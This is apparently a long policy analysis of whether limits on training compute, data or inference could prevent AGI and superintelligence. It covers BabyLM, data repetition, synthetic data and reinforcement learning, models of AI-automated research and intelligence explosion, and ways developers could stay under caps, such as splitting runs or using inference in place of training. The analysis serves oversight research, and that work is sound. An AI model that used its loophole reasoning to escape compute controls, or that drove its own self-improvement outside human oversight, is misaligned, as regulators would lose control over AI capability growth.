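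The first round drew more than 30 entries, and the best outscored leading large language models on tests of grammar and language understanding. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized data set, though not yet by mechanisms resembling a child's. New training techniques and more passes over the text helped more than giving the model simple text first, as one might with a child.

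*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) added a collection of pictures with text. No entry that used the pictures beat the organisers' own baseline, so adding images has not yet brought the benefit one would expect from the objection about vision. Entries that used more training compute tended to score higher on the same data budget. In 2025, the model that won one ranking in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words to hide as it trained. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) extends the challenge to Dutch and Chinese.

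*BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first round's training text was the kind of language a child would plausibly encounter. It also cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar.

BabyLM supports an upper bound of about 10^8 words for learning grammar, but not for reaching AGI, since none of its models can do a professional's work. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 100 million words ten times over takes only about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, similar to record runs in the NanoGPT contest. Early experiments with a method that learned as efficiently as a child could therefore be just as easy for inspectors to miss as those runs.

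### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repeats are worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of times the model rereads them after the first pass, they found that the training is worth about

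U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

fresh tokens.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.6 × U |
| 40 | 15.2 × U |
| Unlimited | 16.4 × U |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text, while each pass after the fortieth adds almost nothing. With only 100 billion different tokens, a developer could make 40 passes and get the benefit of about 1.5 trillion, not far short of what the standard recipe uses at 10^24 FLOP. This would take enough compute to process four trillion tokens.

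The ceiling of 16.4 is not fundamental either. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language a child encounters. They penalised large parameters about 30 times more strongly than usual, which keeps a model from memorising its text, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that this approach could match a standard one trained on 5.2 times as much data. They then distilled the group into a single model an eighth of its size, which kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

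A fivefold gain is far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap between models and children. But it came from adjusting known techniques, and few people had reason to look for such gains while fresh text was plentiful.

### How much text there is

The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2022) projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 update put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that developers would start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. The estimate rose partly because filtered web pages had turned out to work about as well as books and other curated text, and partly because models can learn from repeated text, which the 300 trillion figure already takes into account.

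At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 27 times Aguirre's proposed cap. The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030 would need around 800 trillion. So if developers kept to that ratio and used only human text, they would probably run out of text before they ran out of chips. A developer who trains smaller models on more tokens per parameter runs out of text sooner.

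Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate. Leading American companies rarely publish such figures. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, so any shortage of human text has not visibly slowed the company.

### Turning compute into data

One reason may be that some of the text is no longer human. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to produce trillions of the tokens in Qwen3's training set. As with distillation, the compute behind such synthetic data depends on whether one counts the model that wrote it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission called *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, point out that even the cost of running the writer is hard to pin down. Developers often generate many samples and keep only the best, which raises the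 question of whether to count the rejected ones. A writer with N parameters that keeps one sample in k spends about

2 × N × k FLOP per token kept

If a 100-billion-parameter model generates training data and one sample in ten is kept, producing a trillion kept tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice MIRI's limit for a whole training run. The EU would count this compute towards training, but a rule that classed data generation as inference would exclude it.

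Training on synthetic text can make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the later models lost the rarer parts of the original data and eventually degenerated. Mixing in human text or checking the output reduces the problem. For example, a program can test code or verify a formal proof, and keeping only what passes adds information that the model that generated it did not have.

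With reinforcement learning, a system can reach superhuman skill at Go without any human example data. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from the rules alone. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Most professional work has no scoring rule as clear as Go's, but parts of programming and mathematics come close, and companies now build thousands of training environments to cover more tasks.

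Suppose a developer writes 10,000 tasks of 500 tokens each, and the model attempts each task 1,000 times, producing 10,000 tokens per attempt. The developer has written 5 million tokens, and the model has generated 100 billion. If a program marks each attempt only as a pass or a fail, the marks contain at most 10 million bits. All three figures are reasonable answers to how much data the model trained on, though one token count is 20,000 times the other. As developers do more of this kind of training, a limit on tokens of text covers less of what their models learn from.

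### Which unit could a data limit use?

| Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Mostly duplicates a compute limit, but favours larger models |
| Different tokens | The developer can repeat text and spend more compute on it |
| Tokens written by people | Synthetic text and reinforcement learning escape |
| Bytes | Comparable between tokenizers, but otherwise no better than tokens |
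| Bits of information from outside the model | Nobody can measure them exactly |

The last unit is the right one in theory. The data threshold for AGI could be defined as the least outside information, in bits, with which some method reaches it on a given compute budget. Because compute can replace data, the threshold is a curve and not a single number. Human beings show that one combination of data and compute is enough, though it may exceed the minimum. Nobody has a lower bound on the data needed at any compute budget, and AlphaGo Zero suggests that very little outside data may be enough for abilities a program can score.

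The most workable unit for a law would be distinct bytes of human-made data, together with the compute spent generating any other data. This measure would help inspectors compare training runs, but it would not be a sound basis for a ban. A limit below the few hundred million words that a person needs would have prohibited BERT, a language model that Google trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018 and that nobody considers dangerous. Any higher limit would allow a system that learns as efficiently as a person. For superintelligence, there is no human example on which to base a limit, and a system that improves by practising against a scoring rule could surpass the best people without needing any more of their writing.

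## From AGI to superintelligence: the compute that comes after training

A limit on training compute or data stops applying once the model is trained, and the developer can then run as many copies as its chips allow. If the model is an AGI, running it faster may be enough for a speed superintelligence, and running more copies may be enough for a collective one. A quality superintelligence, which thinks better than any human, might need far more training.

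### How many workers one training run could become

The chips that trained a model can also run it. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, and suppose it lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips then performed

5 × 10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s

If a human-level worker takes 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, these chips could run about 58,000 workers at human speed. The workers wouldn't sleep or take weekends off, so they would put in as many hours as 240,000 people with 40-hour weeks. The same chips could instead run 580 workers at 100 times human speed, because

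FLOP/s needed = copies × speed × FLOP/s per worker

The result depends heavily on the last term. For an AGI built as a language model, the brain may be the wrong comparison, so the table includes a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. Ten tokens a second is a generous estimate of how much a person reads, writes and thinks in words.

| One worker | FLOP/s per worker | Workers at human speed |
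|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's figure for the brain | 10^14 | 580,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 58,000 |
| The high end of Carlsmith's count | 10^17 | 580 |
| Language model, 10 tokens a second | 2 × 10^13 | 2.9 million |
| The same model, if it needs 100 times as many tokens as a person | 2 × 10^15 | 29,000 |

At 10^21 FLOP/s, the rate that Carlsmith considers very probably enough, the chips could not run even one worker at full speed.

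*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets an unusually concrete standard for superintelligence. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. Matching 30,000 experts at 10^15 FLOP/s each, at ten times the speed, takes 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the AI works around the clock, the requirement falls to about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is slightly more than the chips running the 58,000 workers in the example provide, and less than Aguirre's proposed cap on the compute used to run AI.

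That assumes each copy is as good as an expert. Genewein and colleagues have in mind an AGI that is only as good as a median human, and a crowd of median humans might never solve a problem that experts can. Even so, they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to superintelligence.

A company would probably have more chips than its final training run used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company with the same ratio could run roughly ten times as many workers if it stopped all other research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts similar numbers, with each leading American lab's effective workforce growing from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI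 agents.

### What would keep the number down

The calculation assumes that every chip stays busy, which is harder to achieve when running a model than when training one. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s but can read only about 3.4 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To generate a token, it has to read every parameter it uses, typically two bytes each, and it performs two operations with each one, or one operation per byte. A chip that served a single worker would therefore spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data from memory.

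Developers get around this by running hundreds of workers at once, so that all of them use each reading of the parameters. But each worker also needs memory to store its own work so far, and the amount grows as the job gets longer.

Extra speed is harder to get than extra copies. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 GB of memory, so a model that fills its chips can write only about 42 tokens a second for each worker. To go faster, the developer has to spread the model over more chips, which then spend more time exchanging results. Genewein and colleagues list memory bandwidth and the connections between chips among the constraints that could make further scaling less worthwhile. With ordinary hardware, 58,000 workers at human speed are therefore more realistic than 580 workers at 100 times human speed.

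The workers also have to cooperate. If 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times faster than one worker, and 58,000 would be barely faster than 1,000. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. Human organisations benefit from specialists who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of nearly identical models can get the same benefit. On the other hand, copies can share their memories exactly, and an AGI in charge of a company could talk to every worker, so the group might need much less bureaucracy than people do. No one has yet measured well how these effects balance out for tens of thousands of AI workers.

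### Quality superintelligence has no example

Human brains give an upper bound on the compute needed for AGI, but not for quality superintelligence. The closest examples of quality superintelligence are narrow systems. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Genewein and colleagues exclude both from superintelligence because each excels in a single domain. Both systems show that machine learning can exceed human ability, but they provide little evidence of how much compute it would take to do so in general.

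Both also had a reliable way to score their answers. A game of Go has a winner, and laboratories had measured well over 100,000 protein structures for AlphaFold to learn from. Nobody has such a reliable way to score scientific theories or policies, and people may struggle to grade work that is better than their own. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall a self-improving system.

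They also discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out. A model trained on just as much text as today's, but with only the science known before Newton, seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. If that is right, more training on human text might produce a faster and better-informed human-level thinker, but not one that forms better concepts. A model that can run experiments might still form them, but it would have to wait for the results.

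There is a mathematical theory of intelligence beyond the human level, but it doesn't provide a number of FLOP either. The Legg-Hutter score, named after two of the co-authors, averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Programs can approximate it more closely with more compute, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal gain. The theory describes the top of the scale but does not specify how much compute it takes to get from the human level to any point above it.

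### Inference and reinforcement learning in place of pretraining

A developer can also let one copy compute for longer instead of running more copies. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero shows how much this can improve performance. When the largest network played the move it rated best without searching, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With the same training, but with a search through possible continuations before each move, its rating was 5,185, far above any human's.

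*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how much compute per move can be saved by training with more compute. Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a simpler board game, and found that a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much compute per move to play equally well.

For language models, the best available estimate comes from combining two numbers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper assumes that the useful work AI researchers do is proportional to

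K × e^(γ × ECI)

where K is the inference compute and ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts γ between 0.15 and 0.3, based on a 2023 study by Epoch AI. It also estimates that multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the ECI, so a tenfold increase adds 15 points. Ten times more training compute is then worth as much as 10 to 90 times more inference compute. The paper warns that γ is out of date and combines results from different tasks and generations of models.

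Suppose a developer has to stay within MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP but wants the performance of a model trained with 10^25. For a model with 100 billion parameters, using 90 times more compute on each answer would require about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token of useful output. A million tokens of work would then take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is one fifty-thousandth of the training limit and would not count toward it.

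This substitution has limits. Generating a thousand attempts at a proof helps only if at least one contains the right idea, and it helps much less if no program or person can tell good attempts from bad ones.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much extra pretraining compute would match the gains from reinforcement learning, but Kaplan's figures allow a rough one. OpenAI's score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the pretraining loss hardly changed. If the score rises 6.5 points each time pretraining compute grows by a factor of e, the same gain would have taken about 30 times more pretraining compute. This estimate includes gains from the longer thinking that reinforcement learning made possible, and Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the index, so only the order of magnitude is informative.

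Most limits on training compute already count reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after general pretraining, including reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. A law that counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler proposed in 2024, could now miss half or more of the training compute.

Limiting inference compute directly is difficult. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives four reasons:

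- Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute.
- Many people can run the same agent in parallel, without knowing about each other, and one of the runs may find a dangerous solution.
- An agent can store its results for another agent to use later, so it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins.
- An agent that keeps learning as it works blurs the line between inference and training.

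Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement, and raise the limit gradually as shorter sequences prove safe. This would cover a long-running agent regardless of how its developer trained it. But regulators would have to define what counts as an action, and an agent could do a lot of work in a single action by writing a program and running it.

### Models of AI-run research

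An AGI could also look for better methods, and these might close the gap to quality superintelligence without more chips. Tom Davidson made one of the first detailed models of this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. For example, using ten times as much compute with methods that are ten times as efficient gives 100 times as much effective compute.

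Davidson's model covers the period between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that the second requires 10,000 times more effective compute than the first. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, as chips become 1.5 times better for the money, spending grows 2.5-fold and methods become 3 times as efficient. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. In Davidson's model, partly automated research and rising investment speed up this growth, and his central estimate was about three years. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year of full automation.

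Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit, asked whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion after AI has taken over AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) focus on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, one doubling of research makes the software 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. Doubling cumulative research again takes twice as much work, but 2.3 times as many researchers finish it in 87% of the time, and the next doubling is faster still. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so progress slows.

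In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of about 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Because the range extends below 1, a slowdown is also possible. They estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies similar reasoning to research that AI has only partly automated. Two of its authors explain in a note for METR (2026) that they want to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. Simplified, this happens if

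r × g × 6.5 > 1

Here g is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the ECI, and 6.5 is again the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e. The paper takes r to be 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of methods both roughly tripled each year. The condition is then that g exceeds 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than 15% more productive.

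### What the companies report

AI companies have published several figures that bear on g. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from staff copying snippets from a chatbot to agents writing and editing whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code. Engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code is not the same as more progress, and people will write more code when a model makes it easier.

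Anthropic also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This measure is more relevant, though making a good choice at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project.

At OpenAI, the share of research compute that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but they don't measure research output.

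The most direct evidence on productivity comes from workers' own estimates. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates are unreliable. METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers found that AI tools slowed them down.

METR also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated that each 1% improvement in speed had taken people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Six AI models tried to improve a March 2026 record with budgets of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, agents have made only small contributions so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. If this is right, early gains from automated research will look better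 than later ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the fourfold estimate despite considering it too high. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the required 15%. The paper concludes that the feedback loop could not yet sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger.

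The conclusion is sensitive to the assumption that methods become three times as efficient each year. That rate looks too low for the full training process, so the table recalculates the strength of the loop, r × g × 6.5, with the higher estimates from Ho and colleagues. If the strength is above 1, progress would keep accelerating.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | If AI doubled productivity over the 16 points | If AI quadrupled it |
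|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6 times | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With the most generous figures, the loop would already be strong enough. A doubling seems more plausible than a quadrupling, because people tend to overestimate their own productivity and labour is only one input to research. OpenAI also now spends much more on coding agents, so research inputs may have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would lower r. The paper's conclusion is probably right for mid-2026, but by a smaller margin than its headline figures suggest.

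### How wide the gap might be

Those who expect a small gap argue that an AGI would soon find whatever methods are missing, using the chips its developer already has. A company with 3,000 researchers that added 58,000 AI workers would have about 20 times as much labour. Research gets harder as a field matures, and keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after little more than a year.

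The case for a wide gap starts from the compute that experiments need. OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments in 2024, and adding researchers does not make it possible to run more experiments on the same chips. It may mean running fewer, because AI researchers also occupy chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated how well labour can substitute for experimental compute. Labour looked like a good substitute in one version of their analysis, but a poor one in a version that assumed experiments must grow with the largest models.

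For a rough calculation, suppose quality superintelligence takes 10,000 times more effective compute than AGI. That number is Davidson's figure for an earlier gap, used here because there seems to be no estimate for this one. Suppose also that the number of chips stays fixed and that human researchers would make methods three times as efficient each year.

| Effect of 20 times more labour | Speed of research | Time to close the gap |
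|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up in proportion | 20 times | 5 months |
| Labour and experiments matter equally | 4.5 times | 1.9 years |
| Experiments are a strict bottleneck | No change | 8.4 years |

Automation may also help with only some parts of training. If two steps each take half the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by about half and then levels off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts growth spurts of this kind. It also describes as plausible a scenario in which AI gets much better at tasks that a program can check, such as speeding up code, without improving as much at tasks that take judgement. Benchmark results could then look like an intelligence explosion while quality superintelligence was still a long way off.

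Adding new chips takes longer than writing new software because it requires building factories, power plants and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is closer to theirs than it appears, because an AI could build its successor without doing it any faster than people do.

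### What a separate limit on superintelligence would have to restrict

If the gap is small, a law that allowed enough training compute for AGI but capped it at some higher level would achieve little, because a developer could legally train an AGI and use it to find methods that produce a superintelligence under the cap. To be effective, the law would have to prevent AGI itself, as MIRI intends, or restrict what developers do with an AGI, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model may work on its successor.

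If the gap is wide, a separate limit could hold for some years. But a cap on each training run would not be enough, because a developer could split its research compute into many runs below the cap. The law would have to limit the total compute a company uses for AI research, and lower that limit as methods improve. A government that relied on this would also be assuming that no AGI will find a method that needs much less compute, and nobody can currently show that this is true.

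Neither approach prevents a collective superintelligence, which needs no further research. To prevent one, a government would have to cap the rate at which developers run models at well below the 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s of the example. A hundred million people each using 10,000 tokens a day from a model with a trillion active parameters take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A cap strict enough to rule out 58,000 AGI workers could therefore also restrict a popular chatbot, unless inspectors can tell whether the copies are answering separate customers or working together.

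## The research needed before limits could guide policy

A government that set a limit today would have to guess at many things that researchers could measure, such as how much a developer can achieve within the limit and how quickly that changes. Experiments can't find the minimum compute needed for AGI or superintelligence, because they can't cover methods that nobody has invented.

### Rules for counting FLOP

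A limit of 10^24 FLOP can't be applied consistently until everyone counts the same operations. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and everything after it, while the EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release.

Suppose a developer pretrains the model from the first section, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and then improves it. The figures after the first row are invented.

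| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Writing synthetic training text | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

This model is well below the EU's 10^25 limit by the usual count, but above it by the EU's own rule, even without counting the experiments.

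Auditors could reach different totals for the first row alone. The formula 6ND gives 6 × 10^24. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them later, which can raise the true number of operations to 8ND, or 8 × 10^24. An auditor who multiplied the hours each chip ran by its top speed would get 1.5 × 10^25 if the chips had averaged 40% of that speed.

The rules also have to define when a modified model counts as new. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. MIRI's draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. If inspectors counted each round of post-training separately, eleven rounds of 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP would add up to more than the draft allows for a whole training run. Inspectors should therefore keep a cumulative total across all versions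 of a model.

To test a set of rules, a standards body could give several auditors the records of the same finished training runs. If their totals differed by a factor of two, a regulator would need at least that much margin. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) designed suitable records to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log the chip type, hours, user, model and data for every job. They estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. Nobody has tested that, but even a 20% error would matter less than the choice of rule in the example above.

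### Trials with a fixed budget

The most informative experiment would be an annual contest in which skilled teams each train the most capable model they can with 10^22, 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, including post-training. Testers would then give each model varying amounts of inference compute, since a model that looks harmless when it answers quickly may be dangerous when it can run for a day.

The contest needs two tracks. In one, teams start from scratch and count the compute used to produce any synthetic text, which helps estimate the total compute a capability requires. In the other, teams may learn from any existing model without counting the compute that went into it. The second track is closer to what inspectors would face under MIRI's draft, which leaves older and larger models in use.

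If a team reached a dangerous capability with 10^23 FLOP, a limit of 10^24 would be too high to prevent it. If every team failed, the limit would look only somewhat safer. Even if 20 teams tried independently and all failed, the chance of success per team could still be as high as 14%, because 20 failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Real teams read the same papers, so their attempts would not be fully independent. Their failures would therefore be weaker evidence about current methods, and no evidence about next year's.

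At MIRI's figure of around $1 million for a 10^24 FLOP run, ten teams with one run at each budget would need about $11 million of compute. If experiments used nine times as much compute as the final runs, roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024, the total would be $110 million a year. The NanoGPT and BabyLM contests already work in a similar way, but there seems to be no such contest at 10^22 FLOP or above.

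### Where the gains come from

How quickly a limit becomes outdated depends on progress in algorithms, data and post-training, and existing estimates mostly combine their effects. To separate them, researchers could train a model with every combination of old and new versions of the three, which makes eight models at each scale. They need all eight because the improvements overlap, so adding up separate savings would exaggerate the total. At MIRI's price, training all eight at each of 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would cost just under $900,000 in compute.

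If research showed that new algorithms help mainly at large scale, that would support a low limit, since developers below it would miss the largest gains. If the compute savings were the same at every scale, a low limit would become outdated as fast as a high one. If post-training produced most of the gain with little compute, a limit on pretraining would be close to useless.

Patel and Han have compared old and new data and methods this way, but only up to 10^19 FLOP and without post-training. Companies know far more. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI doing the research. Outsiders cannot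 check this without knowing how much compute each model took.

Companies have started to release related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. A breakdown of where capability gains come from would be more useful for setting a limit.

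### A shared test set

Pretraining loss could help compare companies if they all measured it on the same text. An independent body would collect writing and code that nobody has published, from many fields, and run the test on each company's computers so that neither the text nor the model leaked. It would score the results in bits per byte, which do not depend on how a model cuts text into tokens:

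bits per byte = total loss in nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)

The set has to be large enough to detect small differences. Suppose the gap between two models varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits per byte. To detect an average gap of 0.003 at two standard errors, the testers need

(2 × 0.05 / 0.003)² ≈ 1,100 files

They would also have to replace some files every year, because a company that sees the text can train on it, and keep the rest so that scores stay comparable over time.

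Microsoft has already measured a model on OpenAI's private code, and Pachocki thinks companies can find ways to compare their models if they agree to be open. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which is a harder problem. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki expects progress to look slower near that floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If so, limits spaced evenly by loss would allow increasingly large jumps in intelligence. The floor can be no higher than the best model's loss, but testing models can't establish how much lower it is, so the floor is as hard to bound from below as the minimum compute.

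A shared test set would make a limit on loss enforceable. It would not show where to put the limit.

### Predictions made in advance

Limits can guide policy only if research shows that loss or compute predicts dangerous capabilities before a model has them. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. MIRI cites work that found a close relation between compute and benchmark scores, but warns that benchmarks often fail to match real uses. Patterns are also easy to find in hindsight. In OpenAI's case, nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss.

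A fair test of whether loss and compute help predict what a model can do would start with a sealed list of tasks, such as finding a new flaw in well-defended software or completing an AI research project without help. Forecasters would see the loss, compute and post-training of earlier models and of the next one, then estimate the chance that the next one passes each task. A control group would make the same estimates from release dates alone. If the first group did no better, neither loss nor compute would be adding much to the forecasts.

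The most serious forecasting errors are those that underestimate what a model can do. Suppose forecasters give a new model a 5% chance of passing each of 40 tasks, so they expect it to pass two, and it passes 12. A limit based on such forecasts would have allowed a dangerous model. Even a year of accurate forecasts would be weak evidence that the forecasts are reliable, because companies train only a few frontier models a year. Researchers could add many smaller models to the test, but these would not show whether forecasters can predict the abilities that appear only at the frontier, which matter most.

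OpenAI could start now. An outside group could choose the tasks before the company trains a model with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has set neither a first limit nor a date, so the results could still influence both.

### Testing old limits against later models

Researchers can also test a past proposal by assuming it became law and finding the most capable later model that would have complied. This requires few resources, and a rough version is already possible with public information. The EU's limit fails that rough version. The EU chose the limit partly to cover models like GPT-4, but within two years DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had far outscored GPT-4 while staying below the limit.

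California's limit may have failed too, since IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most 2026 Claude models stayed below it. To complete the test, regulators would need to know how much compute each model used, which Anthropic could tell them in confidence.

These tests are too harsh on MIRI's limit, because MIRI would also ban research into better methods, and no such ban existed in the years the record covers. A better test would apply the best post-training of 2026 to a model pretrained in 2023. If the model then showed dangerous abilities, the people who tested it in 2023 had missed what it could become. If it still fell far short of them after several skilled teams had tried, a limit near its training compute would look safer, provided that the research ban worked.

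### Which results would be bounds, and which would give methods away

| Study | Could it lower the upper bound? | Could it give a conditional lower bound? | Could it spread methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rules | No | No, but every bound depends on them | No |
| Fixed-budget trials | Yes, if a team succeeds | Yes, for the methods the teams tried | Yes, more than any other study |
| Separating the gains | Only by chance | Yes, if the trends hold at larger scale | Yes |
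| Shared test set | No | No | Hardly |
| Advance predictions | No | Yes, for models like those already tested | A little |
| Tests of old limits | Yes | Yes, when new post-training fails to improve an old model enough | A little |

None of the lower bounds would cover future methods. The most informative studies of a limit are also the most likely to help people get around it. For example, a contest to build the best model with 10^23 FLOP would also be research into methods that make limits obsolete.

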